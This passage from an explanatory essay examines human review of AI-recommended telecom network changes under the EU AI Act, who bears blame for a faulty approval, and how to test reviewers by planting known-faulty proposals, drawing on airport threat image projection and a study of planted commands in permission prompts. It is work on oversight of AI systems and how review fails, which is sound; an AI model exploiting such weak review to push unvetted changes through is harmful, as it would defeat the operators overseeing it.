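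Under those examples, neither the system behind the 14:10 request nor one that proposes filters against attacks would be high-risk. The regulation's own wording is less clear. A bad reroute can keep people from reaching emergency numbers, as the Rogers outage did, though that outage didn't involve AI. One could reasonably argue that a system able to cause this endangers health and safety when it fails. The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the EU adopted the final wording. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) describes them as non-binding, with a final version due by the end of 2026, but expects them to influence how national authorities read the law.

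A network company cannot take an AI system out of the high-risk category by adding an approval step. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a legal requirement for high-risk systems that does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk.

The rules for Annex III systems will also apply later than planned, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. It adds that a system already in use before then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for public authorities. A company that installs a system in early 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years, but it would have to consider whether a new LLM counts as a significant change.

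Standards would tell companies in more detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

| Text | Status | Consequence for AI-recommended network changes |
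| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 | Oversight by competent people with support, and logs for six months |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Binding, in force since 27 July 2026 | Pure optimisation is excluded unless a failure would endanger health and safety |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Advice, still a draft | Network optimisation and load prediction are not high-risk |
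| Harmonised standards | Optional, but following them creates a presumption of compliance | Mostly unfinished |
| Draft by Cui and colleagues | Engineering proposal with no legal force | Records, risk levels and human authority over high-impact changes |

Other laws, such as national rules on telecom security or emergency calls, may require some of the same things. A careless approval can also take down a company's network even if the AI Act's duties don't apply to that company.

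### Can the reviewer fairly take the blame?

Three versions of the 14:10 approval lead to the same dropped calls.

In one case, the operator sees the original request, which contains no mention of voice or the other 38 routers. The operator could not have found the fault from the information on the screen, so whoever set the AI system's objective and designed the request is responsible.

In another case, the screen shows everything, but the request is one of 200 in the shift, so the operator has 2.4 minutes for a review that takes six. Blaming the operator would mean blaming them for the company's staffing. If the system were high-risk, the company would find it hard to argue that 2.4 minutes per review is the necessary support.

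In the last case, the operator has the full screen, no other requests and ten minutes, but approves after two seconds. The criticism is fair here, although even this operator may have approved hundreds of sound proposals that gave no reason to look harder.

There is a case for holding reviewers responsible even under poor conditions, because they are professionals who put their name to the change and could refuse to decide on a screen they don't understand. Accountability also reduced errors in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. But operators can realistically refuse only if the software lets them defer, the company doesn't count deferrals against them, and they know that something is missing. The first version of the request didn't indicate that anything was.

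Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort by developers, deployers and users, but that almost the whole burden now falls on users. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place duties on providers and deployers, which is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues propose than current practice is. The Act doesn't settle whether an employer may discipline an operator, which depends on the contract and national employment law.

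A workable rule is to hold operators responsible for how they used the time and evidence they had, and managers for providing both. Applying it requires an audit record that includes the saved screen and the length of the queue. Without those details, the three cases look identical in the record, and the operator is the only person named.

### Testing with known faults

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a company has a trained reviewer and a reject button, but it can't show how often the reviewer uses the button when they should.

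To test whether review works, the company has to give operators recommendations it knows are faulty. It can take sound proposals from its own history and introduce one fault into each, such as an old load reading, a missing voice limit or a template that reaches more routers than the request lists. Operators review these alongside unaltered proposals on the normal approval screen, in a test environment not connected to live routers. They know that tests take place but not which proposals contain a fault.

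Suppose ten operators review 20 proposals each, and 20 of the 200 contain a fault:

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe approvals | 6 of 20 faulty proposals (30%) | Obvious faults make the figure too low |
| Good changes rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | A "good" change may have a flaw that the testers missed |
| Median decision time | 4 minutes | An expert may be fast, and a distracted operator slow |
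| Evidence opened | Source of the faulty figure opened for 11 of the 14 faults caught and 1 of the 6 missed | An open page may go unread |

The first two measures should be read together, because an operator who rejects everything would catch all 20 faults. An operator can also reject a faulty proposal for an irrelevant reason, so the test should count a fault as caught only if the operator names it. If an operator edits the proposal, the result depends on whether the edit removes the fault. The test should count deferrals separately.

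The last two measures help explain the misses. In the example, operators mostly missed faults they never looked at, which points to a lack of time or attention. If they had opened the source each time and still approved the change, they would have misjudged what they saw, and more time would probably not have helped. If eight of ten operators miss the same fault, the company should redesign the screen before it retrains anyone.

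### What 14 out of 20 means

The operators caught 14 of 20 faults, or 70%. With so few faults, luck plays a large part. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the operators could be catching about half of the faults or more than four in five.

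In a year with 50 faulty proposals, reviewers with a 70% catch rate would miss 15. Given the interval around that rate, the number could be anywhere from about 7 to 26. At the earlier figure of €50,000 for each wrong approval, the company can't tell whether these misses cost it €350,000 or €1.3 million a year.

Improvements are even harder to establish. If a new screen raises the result to 17 of 20 in a second test with different operators, the gain is 15 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −11 to 39. If operators caught 140 of 200 faults, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to 63% to 76%. These intervals assume that the results are independent. Here each operator saw about two faults, and one careless operator would affect both results, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

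Collecting more faults takes time. At six minutes per review, the 200 proposals in the example take up to 20 hours. But one in ten of them is faulty, far more than operators would normally see, and people who keep finding faults will look harder. If only one real proposal in 200 is faulty, a test with 20 faults at that rate needs 4,000 proposals and up to 400 hours. That is hardly practical for companies as a separate exercise, which is a reason to consider putting test cases into everyday work.

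### Test images at airports

Airport security tests screeners with threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real bags, the software occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb. The screener should report it as they would a real one. The software then reveals that the picture was a test and records whether the screener found it.

The method measures screeners at their actual work, with the usual queue, noise and tiredness, which a separate exam cannot do. It also gives them something to find on days when no passenger carries a weapon, and immediate feedback when they miss it. Over months it collects enough cases to estimate a useful catch rate, at least for a whole team.

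A high score shows that screeners find the inserted pictures, but not necessarily that they find real weapons. Screeners may learn to recognise a picture they have seen before, or notice that it doesn't quite fit the bag around it. The collection also can't include a type of weapon that nobody has thought of. It is hard to test how well the score predicts the detection of real weapons, because nobody counts the ones that get through unnoticed.

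Anthropic's study of permission prompts used planted commands in much the same way, but in a test environment. A network company that tests operators on live work faces problems that airports don't.

Whether a reroute is faulty depends on the state of the network, whereas a picture of a gun shows a gun at any time of day. A proposal that would overload a path at 14:10 may be harmless by 14:20, so the software has to recalculate the correct answer when the operator decides. The fault must also be in the proposal, not in invented network data. If the request reports a congested link but the monitoring screen shows an empty one, the operator will spot the test or, worse, start repairing a problem that doesn't exist.

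A test proposal could accidentally take effect. To prevent this, the program that sends commands to the routers should block every proposal on a list of tests that neither the operator nor the AI agent can see. The company should first try this in the test environment, stop all tests during real incidents and reveal each test as soon as the operator has decided. Each test also takes six minutes of attention away from genuine requests. One test per shift would give each full-time operator about 200 test cases a year, which would take 20 hours.

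Neither the AI Act nor the guidelines published so far specify a catch rate that counts as effective oversight, so the company has to set its own. It should set a separate rate for each type of fault, because an average of 70% could mean that reviewers catch every stale reading but miss almost every hidden side effect.
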